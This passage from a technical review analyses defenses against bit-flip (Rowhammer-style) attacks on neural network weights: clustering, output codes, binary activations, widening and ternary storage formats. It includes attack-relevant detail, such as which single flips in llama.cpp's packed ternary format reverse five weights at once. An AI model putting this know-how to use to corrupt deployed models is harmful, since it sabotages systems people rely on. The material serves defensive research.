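Clustering increased the number of bit flips every attack used, from 3% more to 11 times as many, but it seldom stopped an attack from succeeding. TA-LBF still worked on all 1,000 images in both settings, with 19 and 51 flips. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), a follow-up, found the same pattern.

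The figure of 51.1 is probably too high. Bai and colleagues started TA-LBF with a limit of 50 flips against the clustered ImageNet network, doubling it if the attack failed, but with a limit of 5 against the undefended one. The average of 51.1 is almost exactly the starting limit, so the attack never searched for smaller solutions. Clustering does seem to have helped considerably, since the gradient descent attack, which had no such limit, needed 5.8 times as many flips as against the undefended network. But clustering also lowered the network's accuracy by almost six points.

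Unlike the other attacks, the bit trojan plants a backdoor that makes the network assign any image with a particular pattern to the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, clustering barely changed the attack's flip count but cut its success rate from 97.3% to 52.3%. Stronger clustering cut the success rate further (right-hand column below).

| Coefficient | Clean accuracy | TA-LBF flips | T-BFA flips | Gradient descent flips | Trojan success |
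|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.16% | 5.6 | 9.9 | 26.8 | 97.3% |
| 0.0005 | 91.42% | 13.5 | 31.0 | 41.3 | 66.1% |
| 0.001 | 91.01% | 18.9 | 45.5 | 52.8 | 52.3% |
| 0.005 | 88.03% | 25.5 | 61.7 | 64.9 | 12.7% |
| 0.01 | 85.65% | 24.6 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 10.1% |

At the highest coefficient, the trojan succeeds about as often as chance with ten classes. A backdoor attacker who adapts to the defense may do better. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) gives an example with another defense, weight reconstruction, which spreads the effect of a damaged weight over other weights. Weight reconstruction held a backdoor's success rate to 32.9% when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attacker who took it into account reached 94.0%.

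For the other attacks, most of the gain is reached by 0.001. Going from there to 0.005 lowers accuracy by three points, and TA-LBF needs about seven more flips. At 0.01, all three flip counts in the table fall again.

### Clustering against output codes

*Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2022) compared clustering with a defense that changes the network's last layer. An ordinary classifier has one output per class, so an attacker can raise the score for "cat" by changing the weights of a single output. The defended network has N outputs between −1 and +1, and each class has its own string of N target values. The network chooses the class whose string best matches its outputs. Any two strings agree in exactly half their positions, so changing one output shifts the scores of many classes. This makes it hard for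 an attacker to misclassify inputs from one class without affecting the others.

The experiments used T-BFA to attack ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The goal was to make the network classify all images of one class as another without affecting the remaining classes. Each reported result is an average over 500 attacks.

| Defense | 8-bit clean accuracy | 8-bit flips | 4-bit clean accuracy | 4-bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
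| None | 75.92% | 7.7 | 72.56% | 9.0 |
| Clustering, coefficient 0.0001 | 74.64% | 26.2 | 70.26% | 14.9 |
| Clustering, coefficient 0.0005 | 68.73% | 48.7 | 65.36% | 28.6 |
| Output codes, N = 1,024 | 72.71% | 121.3 | 70.98% | 143.8 |
| Output codes, N = 2,048 | 73.25% | 145.1 | 71.02% | 122.1 |

The paper's main claim is that attacking a network defended with output codes takes up to five times as many bit flips as attacking one defended with clustering. That ratio comes from the 4-bit networks, where clustering did poorly, and it falls to three at 8 bits. Output codes also kept four to six points more clean accuracy than the stronger clustering setting.

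The averages somewhat overstate the protection that output codes give. The standard deviations for output codes run from 297 to 366 flips, more than twice the averages, while those for clustering are at most 17. With an average of 145 and a standard deviation of 366, at least one of the 500 attacks must have taken more than 1,000 flips. A few very long attacks raised the average, and the typical attack probably needed considerably fewer flips.

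Results on smaller datasets are closer. On CIFAR-100, clustering raised the number of bit flips T-BFA needed against a wide ResNet from 10.1 to 88.4, its best relative result against this attack in these experiments. Output codes with 128 outputs raised it to 121.4, with clean accuracy 0.7 points lower. On CIFAR-10, T-BFA needed 74.9 flips against an 8-bit ResNet-20 with clustering and 281.8 with 64-output codes.

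Combining clustering with an output code isn't worthwhile on these numbers. On CIFAR-10, adding clustering to a 16-output code raised the number of bit flips the attack needed from 95.7 to 113.2 but lowered clean accuracy from 90.67% to 87.55%. A 32-output code without clustering raised the number of flips to 127.9, with 90.72% clean accuracy.

Output codes protect against an attacker who wants to stay hidden. The attacks on 8-bit ResNet-50 reduced accuracy on the untouched classes to about 51%, which counts as a success for the defense because the owner would notice. That drop would satisfy an attacker who only wants to wreck the model, so these figures don't show how well output codes would resist the untargeted attacks above.

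### Why clustering does worse than binary weights

Binary weights resisted attacks better than clustering wherever the same team tested both. Attacks on binary weights needed about twice as many flips as attacks on clustered weights in the *RA-BNN* comparison, and nine times as many in the dissertation. *T-BFA* (2020) reports that binary weights raised the number of flips needed about fivefold and clustering about twofold. Yet arithmetically, a flip in a well-clustered layer should do less harm.

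The most likely reason is that the penalty works on the average weight, while the attacker looks for exceptions. If clustering left just one in a thousand of ResNet-20's weights near zero, the attacker would still have 270 good targets, and needs only about 42. A weight stays near zero when the ordinary loss favors a small value strongly enough to outweigh the penalty, and the network may well be sensitive to such a weight. Binarization leaves no weights near zero because it forces each one to take one of two nonzero values.

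Outliers cause a similar problem because they stretch the 8-bit scale. If one weight were three times the size of the rest, the rest would sit at about 42 steps, and flipping the top bit would change a typical weight by about three times its size, compared with twice in a binary layer. A single outlier adds little to the clustering penalty. Clipping, which Stutz and colleagues used, would limit outliers directly.

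In tests by Bai and colleagues, raising the clustering coefficient stopped improving resistance to bit flips somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, by which point clean accuracy was falling quickly. If resistance depended only on stragglers and outliers, a larger coefficient should have kept helping. A less accurate network tends to separate its classes by smaller margins, so a flip needs to change the output less to cause an error, and this may offset the gain from tighter clusters.

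Another explanation follows from He's suggestion that binary networks learn to tolerate sign changes during training. A clustered weight must cross zero against the pull of the penalty to change sign, so its sign should change less often. An experiment could help separate these explanations by replacing every weight in a finished clustered network with its cluster mean, keeping the 8-bit storage, and attacking the network again. If the flip count rose to the level of a binary network, the stragglers and outliers were the cause of the clustered network's lower count.

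Clustering does keep slightly more accuracy on small networks, about one point in the *RA-BNN* comparison, but it saves no memory.

### Transformers and recent work

All of this evidence comes from convolutional image classifiers. The largest clustered network is ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights. The 2025 and 2026 attacks on language models described earlier targeted ordinary quantized weights, so they provide no direct evidence about clustering.

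Piece-wise clustering may not transfer well to language models. Liu and Chen traced the worst single flips in these models to weights that multiply unusually large inputs. Clustering limits how much a flip changes a weight relative to its neighbors, but it doesn't limit the size of the input. If an input is 1,000 times its normal size, even a flip that changes its weight by 1.28 times the typical weight shifts the sum by as much as 1,280 ordinary terms. And if a language model offsets such inputs with very small weights, clustering would prevent this and somewhat reduce accuracy.

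Few defenders can afford to train a large language model from scratch with a clustering penalty, so most would have to add clustering by fine-tuning a finished model. Özdenizci and Legenstein tried this on image classifiers. Fine-tuning gave higher clean accuracy than training with the penalty throughout, but no additional robustness.

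## Binary activations and wider layers

If only the weights are binary, an unusually large input can still magnify the effect of a bit flip. RA-BNN prevents this in most layers by also binarizing the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. Rakin and colleagues call the result a complete binary network. Every layer has binary weights, and every layer except the first (which reads the image) and the last (which computes the class scores) receives inputs of +1 or −1. Such a network loses a lot of accuracy, so RA-BNN adds channels (the output maps that a layer's filters produce) to recover it.

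### Why a threshold may stop a disturbance

A unit with a binary activation compares its sum with a threshold and outputs +1 or −1, so a flip that doesn't carry the sum across the threshold leaves the output unchanged. *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many flips a unit can tolerate. With weights and inputs of ±1, each flip moves the sum by 2, so a unit whose sum lies a distance d from its threshold tolerates up to d/2 flips. For example, a unit with a sum of 20 and a threshold of 0.5 keeps its output after any nine flips, but ten flips that all lower the sum reverse it. The first layer has much less protection, because its inputs are pixel values from 0 up to some maximum Z and one flip can move the sum by as much as 2Z.

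A filter slides over many positions in an image, and at some of them the sum will be close to the threshold. Suppose a filter has 576 inputs, as in the last group of layers in ResNet-20, and its sums behave like sums of random signs, with a typical size of √576 = 24. One flip then reverses the output at about 3% of positions and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the threshold, and with outputs rescaled to a typical size of 1, the same flip would shift every position by 2/24, or 0.08. The average change with the threshold is about the same, 0.07, because 3% of positions change by 2, so the threshold mostly concentrates the effect of a single flip in fewer positions.

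The threshold helps more against many flips in one filter. A hundred well-chosen flips can change this filter's sum by up to 200, eight times its typical size, and a network with real-valued activations would pass that change to the next layer. With binary activations, the flips can at most give every output of the filter the wrong sign. A 3-by-3 filter in the next layer takes nine inputs from this one, so its sum changes by at most 18, which is less than its typical size. The attacker therefore has to corrupt many filters.

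*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar contrast for random flips. With a step activation, the expected squared error of a unit's output equals the probability that the flips push its sum across the threshold. ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative sums with zero, passes on a large positive error in full. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) likewise reports that activation functions with a limited range bound the errors in 32-bit floating-point networks.

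The last layer has neither safeguard, because its inputs are real-valued and no threshold follows it. In a 2021 preprint, Rakin and colleagues found that the attack's flips on a complete binary network clustered in the last two layers, which they attributed to the last layer's non-binary input.

Large distances from the threshold may also matter less than the count of flips suggests. Buschjäger and colleagues found that networks with larger distances tolerated random errors better, and that training with injected flips increased the distances. But Yayla and Kumar (2026) report in *MCEL* that attempts to train binary networks directly for larger distances failed. A changed unit matters only if it alters the predicted class, so they train for a larger gap between the correct class's score and the others. At a random bit error rate of 1%, their loss function raised the accuracy of a 4-bit network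 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, by 15 percentage points.

### How the network grows

Binarizing the activations cost ResNet-20 almost seven points on CIFAR-10, on top of what binary weights had already cost. One known remedy is to multiply the number of channels in every layer. Rakin and colleagues found that tripling it brings a complete binary ResNet-20 close to its 8-bit counterpart. But each layer's weight count depends on both its input and output channels, so tripling both makes the network nine times as large. Their method, RA-Growth, chooses a separate width for each layer during training:

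1. Start from the complete binary network at its normal width and give each channel, including those that might be added, a trainable real number m.
2. Turn m into a value between 0 and 1 with π = 1/(1 + exp(−βm)). A larger constant β brings π closer to a plain on/off switch.
3. Add noise with the Gumbel-Sigmoid formula, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(log π + g₀ − g₁)/T)). Here g₀ and g₁ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution, and the temperature T controls how sharply p moves toward 0 or 1.
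4. In the forward pass, set the channel's mask to 1 if p is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and multiply the channel's filter by it. A 0 disconnects the filter. In the backward pass, send the gradient through the smooth value p, so that m can learn.
5. Add a channel to the network when its mask first switches from 0 to 1, and stop growing once the widths settle, early in training.
6. Build a new network from the channels whose masks are 1, discard the others and all the masks, and train the weights again.

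If a channel has π = 0.7 (log π = −0.36), noise draws g₀ = 0.9 and g₁ = 0.2, and T = 1, then p is 0.58 and the channel is on. Swapping the two draws lowers p to 0.26 and turns the channel off. The noise is useful because a disconnected filter's weights receive no gradient, and occasionally turning the channel on at random allows those weights to be trained before the channel is kept or removed.

As written, the formula in step 3 turns a channel on with probability π/(1 + π), which never exceeds one half, so even a very useful channel would be off in at least half of the training steps. The usual two-option version of the trick also subtracts log(1 − π), which makes the probability exactly π. It is worth checking which version the code uses before reimplementing the method.

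In place of the straight-through estimator, RA-BNN trains both weights and activations with the rotated binary network's smooth stand-in for the sign function. For |z| below √2/t it is

f(z) = k · (√2·t·z − sign(z)·t²z²/2),

and beyond that it equals k · sign(z). During training t rises from 0.01 to 10, and k is the larger of 1/t and 1. At first the function is almost a straight line with a slope of 1.4. At the end it is flat for every z beyond ±0.14, so it passes a gradient back only for values very close to zero. The attacker's search has to get its gradients through the same activations.

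### Results on CIFAR-10

In the 2025 paper, binarizing ResNet-20's activations as well as its weights raised the number of bit flips needed for a successful attack from the disputed 89 to 1,080, about 12 times as many, and lowered clean accuracy to 82.33%. The increase is only twofold if the baseline is the 541 flips that He and colleagues reported for binary weights alone.

Reducing precision without reaching 1 bit helped much less. When Rakin and colleagues quantized weights and activations to the same width, attacking ResNet-20 took 20 flips at 8 bits, 18 at 6 bits, 25 at 4 bits and 74 at 2 bits.

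The comparisons on the small VGG and ResNet-18 are better controlled because the binary networks all use the same training recipe. The targeted attack makes the network assign all images to one class. "Complete binary" means the network before growth, and the last row of each group is the grown network.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG, 8-bit | 93.47% | 34 flips | 28 flips |
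| Small VGG, binary weights | 92.30% | 48 flips | 67 flips |
| Small VGG, complete binary | 88.75% | 1,969 flips | 3,956 flips |
| Small VGG, grown | 91.75% | 80.39% accuracy after 5,000 | 70.47% accuracy after 5,000 |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | 93.74% | 17 flips | 20 flips |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.70% | 157 flips | 145 flips |
| ResNet-18, complete binary | 91.10% | 666 flips | 493 flips |
| ResNet-18, grown | 92.92% | 39.90% accuracy after 5,000 | 4,230 flips |

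Binary activations multiplied the number of bit flips needed for an untargeted attack by 41 for the VGG and by 4 for ResNet-18. For a targeted attack, the factors were 59 and 3. Network size does not explain the difference between networks. ResNet-18 has more than twice as many weights as the VGG and about 40 times as many as ResNet-20, yet its complete binary version broke with the fewest flips of the three.

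Widening the layers then recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the untargeted attack failed to break either network within 5,000 flips, the limit that Rakin and colleagues set for a realistic attacker. The abstract's claim of up to 100 times more resistance compares those 5,000 flips with the 48 that broke the VGG with only its weights binarized. The paper describes the result as a complete defeat of the attack, which is fair for the VGG, which lost 11 points of accuracy, but much less so for ResNet-18, which lost 53.

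### The targeted attack is sometimes the better untargeted attack

An attack that sends every CIFAR-10 image to one class also cuts accuracy to 10%, the goal of an untargeted attack. An attacker who only wants to destroy accuracy can therefore use whichever attack needs fewer flips. The targeted attack reduced the grown ResNet-18 to 10.99% accuracy with 4,230 flips, so the 39.90% left after 5,000 untargeted flips shows only that the untargeted search missed a more damaging set of flips.

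In the 2021 preprint, growing the complete binary ResNet-20 raised its untargeted flip count from 1,080 to 2,519 but lowered its targeted count from 529 to 226. If the preprint's targeted attack also sent all images to one class, growth more than halved the smallest number of flips known to break the network, making it less robust by that measure.

The split is likely because the untargeted search gets poor gradients from a confident network. Its loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct labels. When a network gives the right class a probability near 1, the gradient at the output is close to zero, and a few uncertain images dominate the ranking of bits. A targeted attack aims for a class to which the network gives a very low probability, so its gradient starts out large. The grown ResNet-20 was the more accurate network and probably also the more confident one,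 which would weaken the untargeted search without making the network any harder to break.

Research on manipulated inputs gives this explanation some support. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) found that class scores were about four times as large in a plain binary network as in scaled or full-precision ones, large enough to make gradients vanish. It also suggested that the jumps of the sign function might be a second obstacle. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) concluded that binary networks show "fake robustness". Adding a single scalar to restore the gradient signal raised the success rate of gradient-based attacks to almost 100%.

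RA-BNN's activation function could cause the same problem for bit-flip attacks. Suppose the attack computes gradients through the function's final form, and the values entering it have a standard deviation of 1. Only about one value in nine then lies within ±0.14 of zero, and the rest pass no gradient back. After several layers, the search would have very little information for ranking bits. An attacker could instead try the smoother function from early in training, which would take no extra computation.

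Other attacks on binary networks also suggest that the standard search overstates how well these networks resist bit flips. In *Bit-by-Bit*, Kundu, Das and colleagues (2024) did more damage to one complete binary network with 150 flips than the standard search did with 950. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) used about ten flips to break a ResNet-18 binarized with RA-BNN's recipe.

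Poor gradients explain why the untargeted count could rise, but not why the targeted count fell. The last layer may be responsible for the fall. In an ordinary ResNet-20 it has only 64 weights per class, so an attacker trying to raise one class's score soon runs out of weights that act on it directly. Extra channels in front of the last layer would provide more of these weights, all with real-valued inputs. The fall could also be partly due to chance, since the result comes from one trained network of each kind and the flip count may depend on which class the attacker chooses. Growth does not always lower the targeted count, since on ResNet-18 it raised the count from 493 to 4,230.

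### The 2021 and 2025 versions disagree

The 2025 paper does not explain why some of its results differ from those in the preprint. All the figures in the table are for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Network | 2021 preprint | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, complete binary | 1,080 flips | 1,080 flips |
| ResNet-20, grown | 2,519 flips | 1,150 flips |
| ResNet-18, complete binary | 17.7% accuracy after 5,000 | 666 flips |

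Both figures that changed fell, which could be because the team improved its attack between versions. That explanation fits the unchanged 1,080 only if the team carried that result over without repeating the attack. In the 2025 figures, enlarging ResNet-20 added little resistance to bit flips. The network became about seven times as large and its clean accuracy rose from 82.33% to 90.18%, but breaking it took only 6% more flips.

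The team may also have trained new networks. Growth is random because Gumbel noise helps decide which channels survive, so two runs can produce layers of different widths. This could explain the two grown ResNet-20s but not the ResNet-18 result, since that network had not been grown.

The ResNet-18 results may be closer than they look. The attack counts as complete only when accuracy falls below about 11%, which is not far below 17.7%. Accuracy often drops quickly at first and then levels off near random guessing, where each further flip changes little. If the 2021 attack had brought the network to 20% within several hundred flips and then stalled, a small improvement in the search could have reached the threshold at 666 flips. Published curves of accuracy against flip count would settle this, and they would describe a defense better than a single flip count.

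Until then, the lower figures are the safer guide, because they show how many flips were enough in at least one attack. The higher figures may only show where a search stopped making progress.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-100

On ImageNet, 5,000 flips cut the accuracy of a complete binary ResNet-18 from 51.9% to 4.3%, and that of the grown version from 60.9% to 37.1%. Both held up far better than the 8-bit network, which fell to 0.1% after 13 flips. The grown network still misclassified 39% of the images it had previously classified correctly, assuming none of its earlier errors became correct answers. It is also about six times as large as the ungrown one, so 5,000 flips changed 0.007% of its weights instead of 0.043%.

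CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern. It took 23 flips to reduce the 8-bit network to 1% accuracy, which is chance level for 100 classes. After 5,000 flips, the complete binary network had fallen from 66.14% to 15.47% and the grown one from 72.29% to 54.22%.

The 2025 paper gives no targeted results for either dataset. On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack succeeded against the grown ResNet-18 where the untargeted attack failed, so 37.1% and 54.22% are best read as upper limits on the accuracy these networks would keep under attack.

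### Does width help on its own?

RA-BNN's growth changes the width, clean accuracy and trained weights together. Tests that only widened ordinary 8-bit networks found modest gains. When Rakin and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the channels of an 8-bit ResNet-20, the number of flips needed rose from 28 to 30 and then 36. Quadrupling the channels gives about 16 times as many weights, a large increase for eight more flips. *DeepHammer* (2020), which carried out bit-flip attacks with Rowhammer, also needed more flips against a ResNet-20 of double width, but still succeeded.

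Results for targeted attacks are similar. Bai and colleagues widened their target network by a factor of up to four, and their TA-LBF attack needed only 2.8 more flips on average. The other attacks they tested weakened more, which suggests that part of the apparent benefit of width comes from weaker search methods. *T-BFA* lists larger networks among the defenses that gave only limited protection. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* found that every attack needed many more flips for VGG than for ResNet and gives VGG's greater width as one reason, but the two designs also differ in other ways, such as ResNet's shortcut connections.

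In theory, width should help more than this. With four times as many inputs, one weight contributes a quarter as much to the maximum sum, and half as much relative to a typical sum. Each channel also matters less to the next layer. But an attacker looks for unusually damaging weights to flip, and a wider network has more weights to choose from.

Bacellar and colleagues argue that width can even be harmful. For a unit with binary weights, each of which flips at random with probability p, they derive an expected squared error of

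4p(1 − p)·Σxᵢ² + 4p²·(Σwᵢxᵢ)².

The first term grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the second can grow with the square of that number. They conclude from this that errors build up faster than the signal in very wide, dense layers. This conclusion looks too strong for binary weights, because the second term is 4p² times the square of the unit's own sum and so remains a fixed fraction of the squared signal at any width.

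Their model also fixes the error rate per bit, so a network with 16 times as many weights has 16 times as many flips. This is reasonable for faulty hardware. But an attacker limited to a fixed number of flips gets no more of them in a larger network, so the result does not show that width helps such an attacker.

In RA-BNN's results, a larger increase in network size did not bring a larger gain in resistance to bit flips. ResNet-18 grew to 2.8 times its original size and needed 8.6 times as many flips under the targeted attack. ResNet-20 grew about sevenfold, and its flip count rose by 6% in the 2025 version. Higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since ResNet-20 gained almost eight points and ResNet-18 less than two. To separate the causes, a test would need to widen a complete binary network evenly, train several copies at each width, and attack each copy with both the targeted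 and the untargeted search.

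## Ternary weights: how they are stored and what a flip does

Adding zero to the two binary values recovers some of the accuracy lost to binarization. But a ternary weight does not fit in one bit, and two bits have four states, one more than it needs. The harm from a flip therefore depends on both the weights and the storage format. In one common format a flip changes a single weight, and in another it can change five.

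### Training with three values

Li, Zhang and Liu (2016), in *Ternary Weight Networks*, keep a real-valued copy of every weight, as binarization-aware training does, and convert the copies to −a, 0 or +a at each training step. The conversion has two rules per layer:

1. Set a weight to zero if its absolute value is at most 0.7 times the layer's average absolute value.
2. Set the scale factor *a* to the average absolute value of the weights that remain.

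As with binary weights, the best scale in squared distance is an average magnitude, here taken over only the weights that aren't rounded to zero. This holds for any threshold. The best threshold has no simple formula, so Li and colleagues calculated it for two assumed distributions. It was 0.67 times the average magnitude of all the weights for a uniform distribution and 0.75 times for a normal one, and they chose 0.7.

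The four weights from the binarization example, 0.30, −0.10, 0.02 and −0.18, have an average absolute value of 0.15, so the threshold is 0.105. Only 0.30 and −0.18 exceed it in absolute value, and the other two weights become 0. The average absolute value of the remaining two is 0.24, so the layer uses 0.24, 0, 0 and −0.24, whereas binarization gave ±0.15.

For normally distributed weights, the 0.7 rule sets about 42% of them to zero. Trained networks can have many more zeros. Malhotra and Gupta (2024), in *Fault Tolerant In-Memory Computing based on Emerging Technologies*, measured 64.8% zeros in a ternary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and 74.1% in one for CIFAR-10. Some methods, such as trained ternary quantization, described in *Loss-aware Weight Quantization of Deep Networks* (2018), use separate scale factors for the positive and negative weights in each layer.

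Published estimates of the accuracy gain over binary weights differ widely. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues reached 92.56% with ternary weights and 90.18% with binary ones. With ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they reached 61.8% and 57.5%. *Implementation of Ternary Weights with Resistive RAM Using a Single Sense Operation* (Laborieux, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020) reports a statistically insignificant gain of 0.26 points for a nearly identical CIFAR-10 network with real-valued activations. Its binary network reached 93.87%, so much of the earlier gap probably came from a poorly trained binary baseline. With binary or ternary activations, the gain was larger, about 0.85 points.

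### Two bits per weight

The simplest format stores −1, 0 and +1 as the codes 00, 01 and 10, and the decoder subtracts one from the code. Code 11 is unused, but the decoder would turn it into +2.

| Stored weight | Code | Low bit flipped | High bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 00 | 01, read as 0 | 10, read as +1 |
| 0 | 01 | 00, read as −1 | 11, read as +2 |
| +1 | 10 | 11, read as +2 | 00, read as −1 |

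Flipping the low bit changes the weight by *a*, and flipping the high bit changes it by 2*a*, the same as a flip in a binary weight. A change of 2*a* is larger relative to the sum in a ternary layer, because zero weights add nothing to it. Take a unit with 64 inputs of +1 or −1. If 74% of its weights are zero, a typical sum is about 4*a*, compared with 8*a* for binary weights, so two well-chosen flips can cancel it, while binary weights need four. By this arithmetic, two-bit ternary weights should be somewhat easier to attack than binary weights and harder than 8-bit ones.

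The unused code also makes it easier to raise a weight than to lower it. An attacker can add 2a to any weight that is −1 or 0 (about 87% of the weights in this example) but can subtract 2a only from the 13% that are +1.

This table matches TQ2_0, a two-bit ternary format in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on ordinary computers. The format's developer, compilade, specifies in *ggml-quants : ternary packing for TriLMs and BitNet b1.58* that −1, 0 and +1 become 0, 1 and 2. According to the commit message for *ggml-quants*, the fast code corrects the finished sum instead of each weight. It multiplies each input by the weight's code, adds up the products and subtracts the sum of the inputs. For an input x, a weight with code 3 therefore contributes 3x − x = 2x, as if it were +2. An older llama.cpp format, since removed, used codes 1, 2 and 3, so its spare code 0 meant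 −2 and lowering a weight was easier than raising it.

### Five weights in one byte

A ternary weight needs about 1.58 bits, so storing it in two bits wastes some space. Five ternary weights have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which fit into the 256 values of a byte. *Spectra 1.1* (2025), a study of ternary language models, proposes this kind of packing at 1.6 bits per weight, alongside a two-bit version.

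In the simplest version, the byte is a base-3 number whose digits 0, 1 and 2 stand for −1, 0 and +1. Flipping the top bit from 0 to 1 adds 128, which is 11202 in base 3 (81 + 27 + 18 + 0 + 2). Five weights of −1 form the byte 0. After the flip they become 0, 0, +1, −1, +1, so one flip changes four weights. In other bytes the addition can carry from one digit to the next. Five zeros form the byte 121, and the same flip turns it into 249, which does not encode any combination of weights.

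llama.cpp's packed format, TQ1_0, works differently. It stores the base-3 number as a fraction of 243, in units of 1/256, rounded up. The decoder multiplies the byte by 3, takes the whole part as the first digit, and repeats with the remainder. This is faster than dividing. Flipping the top bit now shifts the fraction by one half, which is 0.11111… in base 3. The digits added or subtracted are therefore 11111 or 11112, not 11202.

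This format stores five zeros, the most common group in a sparse network, as the byte 128. The table shows how each of the eight possible bit flips changes these weights.

| Value of flipped bit | New byte | Weights after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| 64 | 192 | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 32 | 160 | 0, +1, 0, +1, 0 |
| 16 | 144 | 0, +1, −1, −1, 0 |
| 8 | 136 | 0, 0, +1, 0, −1 |
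| 4 | 132 | 0, 0, 0, +1, +1 |
| 2 | 130 | 0, 0, 0, +1, −1 |
| 1 | 129 | 0, 0, 0, 0, +1 |

A flip in this byte changes 2.75 weights on average. The worst case is the byte 64, which holds −1, +1, −1, +1, −1. Flipping its top bit gives 192 and reverses the sign of all five weights. The five weights lie 32 positions apart in the same row of the weight matrix, so they contribute to the same sum. If the signs of their inputs make the five changes add together, one flip moves that sum by 10a, five times the limit for a two-bit or binary weight. Such groups are rare but not hard to find. With 74% zeros and independent weights, a network of a billion weights would contain roughly 15,000 groups with this pattern or the same pattern with all signs reversed.

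BitNet models, a family of ternary language models, have their own runtime, which *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) calls the reference for such models. *Bitnet.cpp* (2025) describes its formats, two of which take 2 bits per weight. A third, TL2, takes 1.67 bits per weight and stores each group of three weights as a sign bit and a 4-bit index into a lookup table. Flipping the sign bit negates all three weights, which changes the sum by up to 6a. The index uses only 14 of its 16 possible values, one for three zeros and 13 for the other patterns, ignoring sign. If a flip produces one of the two unused values, the effect depends on what the table holds there.

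Both llama.cpp formats also attach a 16-bit scale factor to every block of 256 weights. These scale factors make up 3.7% of the bits in the packed format and 3.0% in the two-bit one. In 8-bit language models, Abumandour and colleagues put the share of high-precision bits below 0.04%. This share matters even for random faults. When they flipped up to 64 random bits in six small 8-bit networks for images and audio, median accuracy barely changed in five. The sixth, DS-CNN, keeps 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit parameters, and its accuracy fell to chance in a third of runs. Damage to a llama.cpp scale factor should spread less far, however, because each one covers only 256 weights.

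### Making the unused code harmless

A decoder can treat code 11 as zero. In a byte holding four weights, this takes a shift and two logical operations that clear each high bit whose low bit is also 1. Flipping the high bit of a zero then has no effect, and flipping the low bit of a +1 gives 0 instead of +2. In a network with 74% zeros, these two cases account for more than 40% of random flips. An attacker who knows about the check can still reverse the sign of any nonzero weight with one flip.

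Changing the code removes that option too. Suppose the weight is the high bit minus the low bit, so that 10 means +1, 01 means −1, and both 00 and 11 mean 0. Any one flip then changes the weight by exactly *a*, and reversing a sign takes two flips. This code takes the same amount of storage, and cancelling a typical sum in the 64-input example takes four flips, as with binary weights. However, fewer flips are detectable, because a zero with one flipped bit looks like an ordinary +1 or −1.

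Packed bytes offer less of this protection. In llama.cpp's version, every byte decodes to five legal weights, so no flip can produce +2. However, 13 of the 256 byte values decode to the same weights as other bytes, and the encoder never writes them. A decoder could treat these 13 as signs of damage, but it would catch only about one random flip in twenty and none of the eight in the table above.

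### Random faults in ternary hardware

Hardware designers have tested ternary image classifiers mainly because new kinds of memory are prone to errors. Laborieux and colleagues built a test chip that stores each weight in two resistive memory cells, which hold data as high or low electrical resistance. Low resistance in the first cell and high in the second means +1, the reverse means −1, and high resistance in both means 0. A sensing circuit detects which cell discharges first, and if neither has discharged after 50 nanoseconds, the chip reads the weight as 0.

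They measured the chip's error rates and then simulated the same kinds of error in a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Error | Rate on the chip | Effect in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 swapped | below 0.0001% | most harmful, similar to errors in a binary network |
| +1 or −1 read as 0 | below 1% | intermediate |
| 0 read as +1 or −1 | 6.5% or 18.5%, depending on how the cells were written | small, even at 20% |

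With all three kinds of error at the chip's rates, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 92.05% or 92.02%, averaged over 100 passes through the test images. Most of that loss came from nonzero weights read as 0, although zeros read as nonzero were far more common. Laborieux and colleagues explain that a trained ternary network has already set its least important weights to zero. A preliminary version of the work, *Low Power In-Memory Implementation of Ternary Neural Networks with Resistive RAM-Based Synapse* (Laborieux, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020), grouped the two kinds of error involving zero and found that they reduced accuracy only at rates about ten times higher than swapped signs did.

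Malhotra and Gupta studied manufacturing defects that leave a memory element stuck at 0 or 1. Their ternary cell uses the high-bit-minus-low-bit code, which can write zero as either 00 or 11, and their repair method, TFix, relies on this redundancy. If a stuck element turns 00 into 10, TFix sets the healthy element to 1, so the cell reads as zero again. It cannot repair a damaged +1 or −1. They simulated random faults at rates up to 10% in ternary ResNet-18s, with the first and last layers at full precision, and averaged 100 trials per rate. At a 5% fault rate, TFix raised accuracy by 3.68 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 on CIFAR-100. The largest gain was 11.07 points, with 3% to 6% more energy use. At a 10% fault rate, TFix beat running three copies of the network and averaging their outputs, which takes three times the chip area.

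The two studies are hard to reconcile. Misreading up to 18.5% of the zeros barely lowered accuracy for Laborieux and colleagues, yet Malhotra and Gupta gained nearly four points on the same dataset by repairing only the zeros at a 5% fault rate. The number of zeros doesn't seem to explain the difference. If half of the defects are stuck at 1, about 5% of the zeros in Malhotra and Gupta's ResNet-18 are wrong, and their squared error is about 14% of the squared size of a typical sum. In the other network, that share would be 13% if 42% of the weights were zero, and higher if more were. Depth is a likelier cause, since ResNet-18 has about three times as many layers in which errors can build up. Bacellar and colleagues also list shallow networks among the designs that tolerate random flips better, but neither hardware study varied the depth.

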